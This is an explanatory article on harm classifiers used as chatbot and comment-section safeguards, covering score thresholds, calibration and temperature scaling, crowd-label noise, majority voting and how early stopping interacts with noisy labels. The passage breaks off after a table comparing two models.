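# Early stopping, held-out calibration checks and the confidence scores of harm classifiers trained on crowd labels

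## Scores, thresholds and the two usual safety checks in training

A harm classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the text is to break a policy on harm or misuse. Operators of chatbots, comment sections and similar services use these classifiers because nobody can read everything that users write. A safeguard compares the score with a threshold that the operator has chosen beforehand, then lets the text pass, blocks it, or escalates it to a person or to a slower and better model.

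Many harm classifiers learn from crowd labels, which crowd workers or contractors produce by reading example texts and marking each one harmful or benign. If several people mark the same text, a vote often decides its label. Some of these labels are wrong, and a large neural network can learn those along with the right ones. Developers usually guard against this by stopping training early and by checking the model on held-out data, meaning examples not used to adjust it. Both methods come from general machine learning, where the aim is mostly to get as many answers right as possible.

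### One message through a safeguard

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the classifier returns 0.62. The question may come from a careful parent or from someone who intends harm, and the score has to reflect that uncertainty. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), a paper on an open-source safeguard platform, gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as example thresholds. The safeguard would block the question at 0.3 or 0.5 and let it through at 0.7. The question would also go through at 0.8, the default in the older news-comment software documented in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. When a comment scores above the threshold, that software warns the writer and offers a chance to rephrase. If the new version still scores too high, the software holds it for a moderator.

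Some safeguards use a second threshold to decide what to escalate. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guardrail for chatbots in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the probability of the class "unsafe" reaches 0.43. It sends any other prompt to review if no class has a probability above 0.55, and allows the rest. Its developers picked these values on a development set of 348 examples, and they keep a lower refusal threshold of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts.

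A classifier can also escalate traffic to another model. *PGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that takes little compute and scores all traffic, and a stronger guard model that examines only what the first one flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a similar cascade, in which the first stage uses the chatbot's internal activations. A flag at that stage now leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so more false alarms are acceptable there. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. OpenAI's free moderation model returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). OpenAI's guide *Moderation* advises developers to start from the flag and to use the scores for things like routing and human-review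 queues.

### The same decisions from different scores

Judging whether a safeguard was right requires a label to compare it with. A trusted label is the label that careful experts give when they apply the written policy. It counts as the true label, so "truly harmful" means harmful by the trusted label. This definition requires a written policy. Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, learn from a list of rules that allows help with college chemistry homework but forbids help with synthesising Schedule 1 chemicals (the weapons agents and precursors that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly). Without such rules, experts have no way to settle disagreements, and different datasets end up labelled by different criteria. Wang and Li criticise two public benchmarks, ToxicChat and OpenAIModeration, for such inconsistent criteria.

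Here are ten invented items with their trusted labels and the scores of two classifiers.

| Item | Trusted label | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 3 | benign | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 4 | harmful | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 5 | harmful | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 6 | benign | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 7 | harmful | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 8 | benign | 0.03 | 0.20 |
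| 9 | benign | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 10 | benign | 0.01 | 0.14 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers flag items 1 to 5 and pass the others. Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags, here four out of five, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, here one out of five, or 20%. Accuracy, the share of all items that it classifies correctly, is 80% for both. A test at 0.5 therefore shows no difference between the two classifiers, but they differ at a threshold of 0.9. Classifier A still flags the same five items, while classifier B flags none, so B's recall and false-positive rate both fall to zero.

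A threshold of 0.5 is a common default, but often a poor one. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that the guard models ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B had their highest F1 at thresholds around 0.1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. *FlexGuard* (2026) proposes either fixing the threshold by policy (20, 40 or 60 on its 100-point risk scale for strict, moderate and loose enforcement) or choosing the value that gives the highest F1 on a small labelled set.

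Other teams fix the false-positive rate first and report recall at that rate. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had the model Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations, and it flagged 78% of the potentially harmful ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. The reference labels came from a stronger classifier, so the 78% is agreement with another model and could differ from recall on trusted labels.

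If a classifier scores harmful texts higher than benign ones, some threshold will separate them. An operator with good labels can find that threshold even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities, and it hardly matters whether it is 0.1 or 0.9. Inaccurate scores become a problem when people rely on the number itself. They may choose 0.9 because they want at least nine in ten blocks to be justified, or keep the old threshold when they switch to a new version of the classifier.

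### When a score means what it seems to mean

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that 80% of the items it scores 0.8 are harmful. No finite dataset can confirm this for every score, so the usual check sorts items into bins of similar scores and compares each bin's average score with its actual share of harmful items. A reliability diagram plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the actual share on the vertical axis. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high.

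The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one figure. For a harm score it is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert h_b - s_b \rvert$$

where *B* is the number of bins, *n* the number of items, *n_b* the number in bin *b*, *h_b* the share of them that is truly harmful and *s_b* their average score.

With ten items, two bins are enough, one for scores above 0.5 and one for the rest. Classifier A's scores average 0.97 in the upper bin, where four of the five items are harmful, so the gap is 0.17. In the lower bin they average 0.03 and one of the five items is harmful, so the gap is also 0.17. Each bin holds half the items, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.17. Classifier B's scores average 0.806 and 0.194 in its two bins, where the harmful shares are again 0.80 and 0.20, so its ECE is 0.006.

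The formula differs slightly from the one in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which most later work follows. That version compares accuracy with the model's confidence in whichever class it predicts. An item with a harm score of 0.1 then counts as a "benign" verdict with 90% confidence and lands in the same bin as an item scored 0.9. This is awkward for a safeguard, because harm scores that are too high among flagged texts can cancel out harm scores that are too high among passed ones.

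ECE is an average, so a small bin near the blocking threshold can be badly miscalibrated without changing it much. A low ECE also doesn't show that a classifier can tell harmful items from harmless ones. Half the items in the table are harmful, so a classifier that gave every item a score of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish between them.

### How a language model produces a score

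Many current harm classifiers are guard models, that is, harm classifiers built on a language model. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it computes a raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Llama Guard, for example, receives instructions together with the text to classify, and its first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe". Wang and Li compute the score from the logits *z* of these two tokens:

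$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. If "unsafe" has a logit of 3.1 and "safe" has a logit of 2.6, the score is 0.62, the same as for the question about cleaning products.

*TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for Taiwan, uses a variant that takes the probability of the token the model produces and subtracts it from one if that token is "safe". The two methods agree when tokens other than "safe" and "unsafe" have negligible probability. If "safe" has probability 0.90, "unsafe" 0.06 and all other tokens together 0.04, the formula above gives 0.06 and TWGuard's rule gives 0.10.

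Qwen3Guard, which can also answer "Controversial", is a harder case. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses the probability of "Unsafe" as the score, and in a stricter variant adds the probability of "Controversial". This seems to refute Wang and Li's claim that nobody can put a threshold on the model's token probabilities because its output begins with fixed text and the verdict comes later. It also shows how much a score can depend on the evaluator's choices.

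In every variant, the score is the probability that the model will write a certain word. Someone has to check separately, against labels, whether 62% of the texts that score 62% are harmful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this kind of check in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They observed that work on guard models had concentrated on correct classification and neglected the reliability of the models' confidence scores.

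### Stopping early

Training adjusts a network's weights, its internal numbers, so that its outputs fit the labels more closely. One pass through all the training data is an epoch. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) that training over several epochs remains the standard way to fine-tune a model for a specific task. Each further epoch can fit the network more closely to individual labels.

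Developers therefore divide their labelled data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to make choices during development, such as how long to train. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use it to estimate performance on new data. For the experiments in *Early Stopping*, Prechelt used 50% of the data for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing.

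Early stopping means keeping the version of the model from the training step where a chosen measure was best, instead of training to the end. Real validation error curves are bumpier than the textbook one, which falls to a minimum and rises again as the network begins to overfit. One that Prechelt shows has 16 local minima before severe overfitting sets in at about epoch 400. The lowest is at epoch 205, and a rule that stopped at the first rise in error would miss it.

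Patience is the number of epochs without improvement that the developer will tolerate before training stops. Suppose the validation loss after each of eight epochs is 0.52, 0.41, 0.38, 0.39, 0.37, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.43. With a patience of one, training stops after epoch 4, and the best model is from epoch 3. With a patience of three, training stops after epoch 8, and the best model is from epoch 5. Keras' *EarlyStopping*, a widely used implementation, keeps the weights from the last epoch unless the developer sets an option to restore the best ones.

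*Generalization in Deep Learning*, from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls early stopping crucial when labels are noisy, since networks tend to fit correctly labelled items before mislabelled ones. The developer still has to choose what to monitor. Validation error is the share of wrong answers. The validation loss, which Keras monitors by default, is usually the log loss. This is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the item's actual label. Classifiers A and B in the table both have an error of 20%, but A's log loss is 0.70 and B's is 0.48. A constant score of 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69, slightly better than A's, because A gave the actual labels of items 3 and 7 probabilities close to zero.

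### Rescaling the scores

When the held-out check shows scores that are too extreme, the standard remedy is temperature scaling. It divides all of the model's logits by one number *T*, the temperature. For a harm score with two possible labels this amounts to

$$\text{new score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The developer keeps the weights fixed and picks the temperature with the lowest log loss on validation data, which can be the same data used for the other choices. Fitting only one number leaves little room for overfitting. Guo and colleagues used the method to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

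Classifier B is classifier A with a temperature of 2.5, which is roughly the temperature that best fits the ten labels. A score of 0.97 from classifier A corresponds to *z* = 3.48. Dividing this by 2.5 gives 1.39, which corresponds to a score of 0.80.

As Guo and colleagues stress, temperature scaling does not change a model's accuracy, because it moves no score across 0.5. But it does move some scores below 0.9, and a safeguard with its threshold there would have blocked five items before the rescaling and none after it.

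Researchers have also judged stopping rules mostly by accuracy. Prechelt compared 14 of them over 1,296 training runs, measuring training time and test-set error. A safeguard acts on the classifier's score, so it also matters whether a rule that picks the most accurate model picks one whose scores are calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the items scored 0.9 are harmful.

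## How crowd labels of harm go wrong

A classifier trained on crowd labels learns what workers marked as harmful, which can differ from what is harmful under the policy. Label noise is any process that makes crowd labels differ from trusted ones. Workers skim a text and click the wrong button, or misunderstand their instructions in a way that skews all their labels in one direction. They miss harm that only a specialist would notice, and they disagree about what harm is. Having more workers label each text removes most careless errors but does much less to fix the other problems.

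### Slips and one-sided errors

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used collection of questions and chatbot answers with safety labels. More than 70 crowd workers, all with a college-level education and good English, checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. They could mark a pair safe only if it raised no risk in any category. A quality-control department rechecked their work. Workers who later ranked the answers could also flag a safety label that looked wrong, and the research team then corrected it.

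Not every dataset is checked this thoroughly, and some labelling mistakes remain. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) points to a likely one in JailJudge, another safety dataset. A prompt asks for a fake news article that will cause panic, the chatbot offers to help, and the human label is "safe". The problem is clear without special knowledge, so the labeller may have skimmed the exchange. The labeller may also have chosen "safe" deliberately, since the reply doesn't yet contain an article.

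The labelling miss rate, *m*, is the chance that workers label a truly harmful item benign. The labelling false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that they label a truly benign item harmful. If a worker guesses at random on 10% of items of either kind and labels the rest correctly, half the guesses are wrong, so *m* and *f* are both 5%.

One-sided errors raise only one of the numbers. In BeaverTails, a worker who forgets one of the 14 harm categories may mark a harmful pair safe, but forgetting a category can't make a safe pair look harmful, so this mistake raises only *m*.

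DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety, contains a good example of false alarms. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a small set of rules to each rater's labels and compared these with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters were judging the whole conversation, so they systematically marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. These errors raise *f*.

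For a given *m* and *f*, the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong depends on how common harm is in the data. Take 1,000 texts of which 100 are harmful, with *m* at 20% and *f* at 5%. The workers correctly label 80 texts harmful and wrongly label 45 benign ones harmful, so 36% of the "harmful" labels are wrong. About 55% of BeaverTails items are labeled "unsafe", because the questions came from people trying to provoke bad answers. If 55% of the 1,000 texts were harmful, the same two error rates would make only about 5% of the "harmful" labels wrong.

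### Errors that depend on the text

Suleymanov and colleagues give a second example from JailJudge, in which a chatbot explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The human label is again "safe". The answer is harmful under a safety policy from the industry consortium MLCommons, which forbids presenting false information as fact, especially where it may harm the public. A worker without medical knowledge could easily mistake the advice for a harmless home remedy.

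The item was found using a system in which one language model argues that a text breaks the policy, another defends the text and a third decides. All three are given the relevant policy passages. Examples found this way show that such errors occur, but not how often. They also depend on the policy the auditor picks, which may differ from the one the original labellers had.

Dialect can cause errors too. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of how people in the United States rate offensive and racist language. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs.

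In the first study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. People who thought that hate speech does harm found them more offensive (0.45). People with more racist beliefs also rated harmless posts in African American English as more racist. That correlation was only 0.09, but in the second study conservative raters also found posts in this dialect more offensive and more racist. Black and white raters in the first study didn't differ detectably in how offensive they found posts in the dialect.

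Sap and colleagues asked workers for personal opinions and gave them no policy to apply, so the figures aren't error rates. But the figures suggest that under a policy that banned racist content and allowed dialect, the same workers would miss some racist posts and wrongly flag some harmless ones, and that both error rates would vary with who signed up for the job.

This kind of noise is called input-dependent because its rate varies with the content of the item. A single *m* and *f* can't describe it. Suppose workers miss 5% of open threats and 60% of threats in coded language. If one threat in ten is coded, *m* averages 10.5%, and if half of them are coded, it averages 32.5%. Neither average matches the miss rate for either kind of threat, and the average goes out of date when the mix changes, for instance because people have noticed that coded threats get through.

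Random slips leave no pattern for a classifier to learn, but errors that depend on the input do. If workers usually pass coded threats, the classifier can learn that coded threats are benign and give new ones low scores. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) discuss the related case of classifiers that treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of toxicity. They list biased labellers as one possible cause, along with who is online and which comments developers choose to label. Their tests assume reliable labels, which they say is a significant assumption, so they used two datasets. One contains artificial sentences whose labels are certain by construction, and the other has nearly two million real comments with many ratings each. The extra ratings help against random slips but would not help much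 if most raters shared a bias.

### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Sometimes workers read a text attentively, understand it and still disagree. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some disagreement, including over whether participants would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform at all.

Training annotators doesn't necessarily make them agree. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, gave the same 1,000 tweets to five annotators, who had all spent at least six weeks labelling hateful content on other projects and then had two more weeks of training. One labelled 12 tweets as toxic and another labelled 103. They had only a one-sentence definition of toxicity to work from, which left a lot to their judgment.

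Three crowd workers labelled each of the 20,148 social media posts in HateXplain as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. The workers also disagreed on 950 test posts, and for 405 of these (42.6%) they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the workers drew the line between offence and hatred in different places, and that carelessness is a poor explanation. HateXplain's workers had to highlight the words that justified their label. In 58% of the pairs of workers who disagreed on these 405 posts, the words both had highlighted made up more than half of all the words either had highlighted. That is good evidence that they were reading the posts. Some may still have clicked the wrong label afterwards, and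 Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three labels per post are too few to tell a different standard from a mistake.

The dispute between "hate speech" and "offensive" also matters less for a safeguard that blocks both. The other 545 posts matter more, because at least one worker chose "normal" and at least one didn't. Those posts, which have no agreed answer on whether to block them, are still a large share of the test set, at a little under 30%.

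### From agreement rates to error rates

Most published figures on label quality are agreement rates, because measuring agreement doesn't require experts. Ji and colleagues report that BeaverTails workers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time in the larger version of the dataset, where each item has 3.34 labels on average. The smaller version has one worker per item, so agreement can't be measured there.

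With only two possible labels, exactly one of two disagreeing workers must be wrong. This gives a simple relation for a pair of workers:

$$\text{average error rate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of items they disagree on}) + (\text{share of items both get wrong})$$

If two typical workers agree on 81.68% of items, they disagree on 18.32%. One of them is wrong on each of those items, so their average error rate is at least half of 18.32%, or about 9.2%. Items that both workers get wrong add to that rate. If the workers make their mistakes independently and at the same rate on all items, these shared errors add about one percentage point, for a total of 10.2%. But if both would label the raw-egg cure harmless, their agreement rate goes up even though both are wrong. The agreement rate therefore can't be used to measure shared errors, which requires comparing the crowd's labels with trusted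 ones.

The same caution applies to language models, which developers increasingly use as annotators. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label BeaverTails answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Any two models disagreed on 10–20% of the items, so a pair's average error rate is at least 5–10%. The researchers estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabeled BeaverTails. This is a rough guess, because it assumes that people would disagree across the whole dataset of about 30,000 items as often as the models did on one category. The researchers think the true number could be higher, since earlier studies found more disagreement among people than among models.

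A detailed policy probably helps annotators agree. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators, with their one-sentence definition, reached 0.37. Three annotators who labelled chatbot answers for Suleymanov and colleagues under the MLCommons policy reached 0.786. But those chatbots were answering attempts to get around their safety training, and the answers may have been easier to judge than rude tweets about politicians.

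### What a majority vote can and cannot repair

Suppose three workers label each item and the majority decides. If each worker is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are wrong:

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

For *e* = 0.2 this is 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104, so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, at three times the cost.

| Each worker's error rate | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
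|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Voting works best where workers are already accurate. On texts that most workers get wrong, such as the coded threats with a 60% miss rate, voting makes the labels worse, and using five workers makes them worse than using three.

Majority voting can make errors more one-sided. If workers miss 30% of harmful items and raise false alarms on 5% of benign ones, a majority vote among three lowers the miss rate to 21.6% and the false-alarm rate to 0.7%. The miss rate goes from six times the false-alarm rate to about 30 times.

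All of this assumes that workers make errors independently. Suppose instead that everyone misunderstands the same 10% of items, and that workers make enough independent slips on the rest to bring each worker's overall error rate to 20%. The majority of three is then wrong on 13.1% of items and the majority of five on 11.0%, and adding more workers can't bring the rate below 10%.

When workers disagree about what harm is, a majority vote settles the label but discards the record of their disagreement. A post with two votes for "offensive" and one for "hate speech" gets the same label in the training data as a post unanimously labeled "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues trained a small language model on HateXplain's majority labels, and it matched those labels on 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of disputed ones. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since the "correct" label for a disputed post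 is itself the result of a split vote.

Training the model on vote shares, such as two-thirds "offensive" and one-third "hate speech", instead of majority labels left its accuracy almost unchanged but lowered its confidence. On posts disputed between "hate speech" and "offensive" that the model got wrong, its average confidence was 0.71 with majority labels and 0.65 with vote shares.

Oesterling and colleagues object to routine majority voting because the result doesn't show whether a disagreement came from a misread task, an unclear policy or a real difference in values. A misread task requires better instructions, an unclear policy requires a clearer one, and a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should count.

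### Perspective API and the opinion of readers

Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored online comments since 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score is supposed to be the chance that a reader would see the comment as toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), which used the service to study social media posts, takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven out of ten people would see the comment as toxic.

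Jigsaw retrained the underlying model from time to time, and a new model can give the same comment a different raw score, which causes problems for a website that has fixed its threshold at 0.8. Jigsaw therefore recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from raw scores to observed frequencies and is more flexible than temperature scaling. Jigsaw did not publish the full details, but Vidgen and colleagues understood the main purpose to be keeping 0.8 a useful cutoff across versions.

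Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, deny that the result could be read as a share of readers. Jigsaw's documentation describes a reference set in which half the comments are toxic, and few real discussions are like that. In such a set, a calibrated score of 0.8 means that toxic comments are four times as common as others at that score. If only 5% of a site's comments are toxic, there are 19 harmless comments for every toxic one. The ratio at 0.8 then becomes 4 to 19, and only 17% of the comments with that score are toxic. (This assumes that toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the reference set.)

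Vidgen and colleagues had five annotators label 1,000 tweets addressed to candidates in the 2017 British election, with 50 from each score band of width 0.05. The scores therefore averaged about 0.5, and if they had been calibrated, roughly 500 of the tweets would have been toxic. Even the annotator who found the most counted 103. At a score of 0.7, the chance that a majority of the annotators called a tweet toxic was about 20%. If seven in ten readers found each of those tweets toxic, a majority of five would have done so 84% of the time.

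The reference set alone could explain this gap, because in a stream where one tweet in ten is toxic, a score of 0.7 from a set that is half toxic corresponds to about a 21% chance that the tweet is toxic. The annotators may also have been atypical readers, since all were university-educated and aged 18 to 30. Recalibrating on 80% of the labelled tweets improved the scores for the rest, lowering their Brier score (the mean squared difference between score and label) from 0.25 to 0.06.

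Individual scores can also change even when a cutoff stays useful. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing language models, with a later version of Jigsaw's scoring service. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only about 200 went the other way. Hartmann and colleagues complain that Jigsaw made such updates without version numbers, so researchers couldn't tell which model had produced a score.

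The published definition of a toxic comment did not match the labelling instructions. The definition required a comment to be rude or disrespectful and also likely to drive people away, but the instructions let workers mark a comment toxic if it met either condition. A worker who followed the instructions could therefore mark any rude comment toxic, even one unlikely to drive anyone away, which would be a false alarm under the published definition.

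It is also unclear which readers' judgments a harm score reflects. Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with how racist their participants found the posts. The correlation was 0.29 for participants who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. The difference is just short of statistically significant by the usual standard, and they call this part of their work a pilot study.

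Researchers will have little opportunity to investigate further because the service will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but after the shutdown nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score new text.

### When the crowd can be wrong

A score meant to estimate reader opinion should reflect disagreement among readers. If six readers in ten find a joke offensive, the right score is 0.6, and the other four haven't made a mistake. Hartmann and colleagues want the scores of any successor to Perspective to reflect how far people agree. This suits a comment section, where the operator wants to know how readers will react.

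Crowd labels can measure reader opinion accurately and still be wrong under a misuse policy. Suppose a classifier enforces rules like Anthropic's on chemical weapons, and a text describes a step towards making such a weapon in the dry language of a textbook. One worker in ten flags it, giving a label of 0.1. That label is exactly right as an estimate of reader opinion, but the text is harmful under the policy, so nine of the ten workers are wrong. Asking a thousand more would only confirm the 0.1. A classifier whose scores perfectly matched the workers' votes would let the text through at any ordinary threshold.

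Critics could object that a policy is also somebody's opinion. In the DICES dataset, some chatbot replies changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting a harmful remark. The safety experts labelled these replies safe, but some raters labelled them unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues say the raters had a point, because the policy didn't settle whether changing the subject was enough. They add that clarifying such a rule often requires a value judgment.

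This objection is strongest for offensive speech, where the question is mostly about values and experts have no special claim to be right. It is much weaker for the chemistry text. Forbidding help with chemical weapons is also a value judgment, but hardly anyone disputes it, and whether a given step helps to make such a weapon is a question for chemists.

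## What early stopping does for accuracy

In *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) trace the modern interest in how networks memorise wrong labels to two papers from 2017. Chiyuan Zhang and others showed that an ordinary image network can fit its whole training set however many labels are wrong, but then does badly on new images. Devansh Arpit and others found that networks tend to learn easy patterns first, then gradually memorise individual examples.

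Early stopping makes use of the order in which a network learns, with the patterns first and most of the wrong labels later. Song and colleagues trained a network on small photographs, 40% of them wrongly labelled. It memorised most of the wrong labels late in training, while its error on new photographs rose sharply. A developer who stops training before that period gets a network that has learned the patterns but few of the errors.

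### Why shared patterns come first

Suppose the training data contain 100 similar threats, of which workers labelled 80 harmful and 20 benign. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With the log loss, each text pulls its own score towards its label (1 for harmful, 0 for benign), and the pull is proportional to the gap between score and label.

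An untrained network gives all 100 threats a score near 0.5, so each label pulls with a force of about 0.5. The threats share most of their wording, so their labels mostly pull on the same weights. The 80 correct labels pull towards "harmful" with a total force of about 40, and the 20 wrong ones pull the other way with about 10. The scores of all 100 threats therefore rise, including those of the mislabelled ones.

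The two sides balance when the scores reach 0.8. The 80 correctly labelled threats then pull with a force of 0.2 each and the 20 mislabelled ones with a force of 0.8 each, so both sides total 16. The wording that the threats share can't lower the loss any further, but the network can still lower it by learning details that set the mislabelled texts apart, such as a rare name or a typo. This takes many more steps, because only one or a few texts pull towards each detail. Learning these details doesn't help the network recognise new threats.

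Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that the same sequence occurs even in a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted features. Their data form two clouds of points, one per class, with almost as many features as examples. Early in training, the correct labels dominate the gradient, and the classifier improves even on the mislabelled points. The influence of the correct labels then fades while that of the wrong labels grows, and with enough training the classifier fits every wrong label. They also trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the training labels at random. The network first predicted the true class of many mislabelled photographs, but later predicted the wrong labels instead.

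### Close to the starting weights

A second argument concerns how far the weights have to move. If two threats differ by one word but one is labelled harmful and the other benign, a network can fit both labels only by turning a tiny difference between inputs into a large difference between outputs, which requires weights far from their starting values. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a lower bound on this distance for a network with one hidden layer. The bound is proportional to the gap between the two labels divided by the gap between the two inputs, so the weights must move further when the texts are more alike.

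The weights move a much shorter distance when the network learns the majority label of each group of similar items. Li and colleagues assume that the data fall into tight clusters and that all items in a cluster have the same true label. The distance the weights need to move then grows only with the square root of the number of clusters, and the number of training steps grows at most in proportion to the number of clusters. After that many steps, the network predicts the true label of every training item, including those that were mislabeled.

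The theorem holds only if the wrong labels make up a limited share of each cluster. The limit is a quarter for two classes coded as −1 and 1. The effect held beyond that limit in an experiment with handwritten digits. Li and colleagues replaced half of the training labels with random ones, and a network they stopped early still gave nearly all of the training digits their true label.

The limit applies to each cluster separately, so a low average error rate is not enough. In the earlier example of coded threats, the average miss rate could be as low as 10.5% even though workers mislabelled most of the coded ones. Because most labels in that cluster are "benign", training pushes the network towards that answer from the first step. The network learns the mistake before it memorises anything, so stopping earlier can't prevent it.

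### Choosing the epoch with noisy labels

Even where early stopping can work, the developer has to know when to stop. One rule that Song and colleagues tested requires knowing the share of wrong labels. If 20% are wrong, training stops when the network's error on the training labels falls to 20%, on the assumption that it has learned all the correct labels by then. This worked less well than tracking the error on a small validation set with clean labels, because networks learn some wrong labels before they have learned all the correct ones.

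Clean labels are expensive, though, and a developer who has only crowd labels must use them for validation too. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, explain why this can still lead to the right epoch. Suppose there are two classes and every label is wrong with the same probability *r*, whatever the text (so that the labelling miss rate *m* and the false-alarm rate *f* both equal *r*). A model disagrees with a label if the model is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. Adding up the two cases gives

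$$\text{noisy error} = \text{clean error} \times (1 - 2r) + r$$

where the clean error is the model's error against true labels and the noisy error is its error against crowd labels. At 20% noise, a clean error of 10% appears as 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.20 = 26%, and a clean error of 5% appears as 23%. Both figures are far too high, but the better model still has the lower one. As long as *r* is below 50%, the epoch with the lowest noisy error is also the epoch with the lowest clean error.

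This assumes a validation set large enough to measure the errors precisely. The noise shrinks the gap between the two models from five percentage points to three, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many items to detect it as reliably as with clean labels. At 40% noise the gap is one point, and the developer needs 25 times as many.

### How one-sided errors can reverse the order

The guarantee does not hold when some errors are more common than others. Toner and Storkey prove that uniform, symmetric noise is the only kind for which the noisy check always picks the best model.

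Suppose half of the validation items are harmful. Workers mislabel 30% of the harmful items as benign (*m* = 0.3) but never label a benign item harmful (*f* = 0). The developer compares models from two epochs of training. Model A catches every harmful item but also flags 10% of the benign ones. Model B flags no benign items but misses 20% of the harmful ones.

| | Harm missed | Benign items flagged | Clean error | Noisy error |
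|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Model B | 20% | 0% | 10% | 19% |

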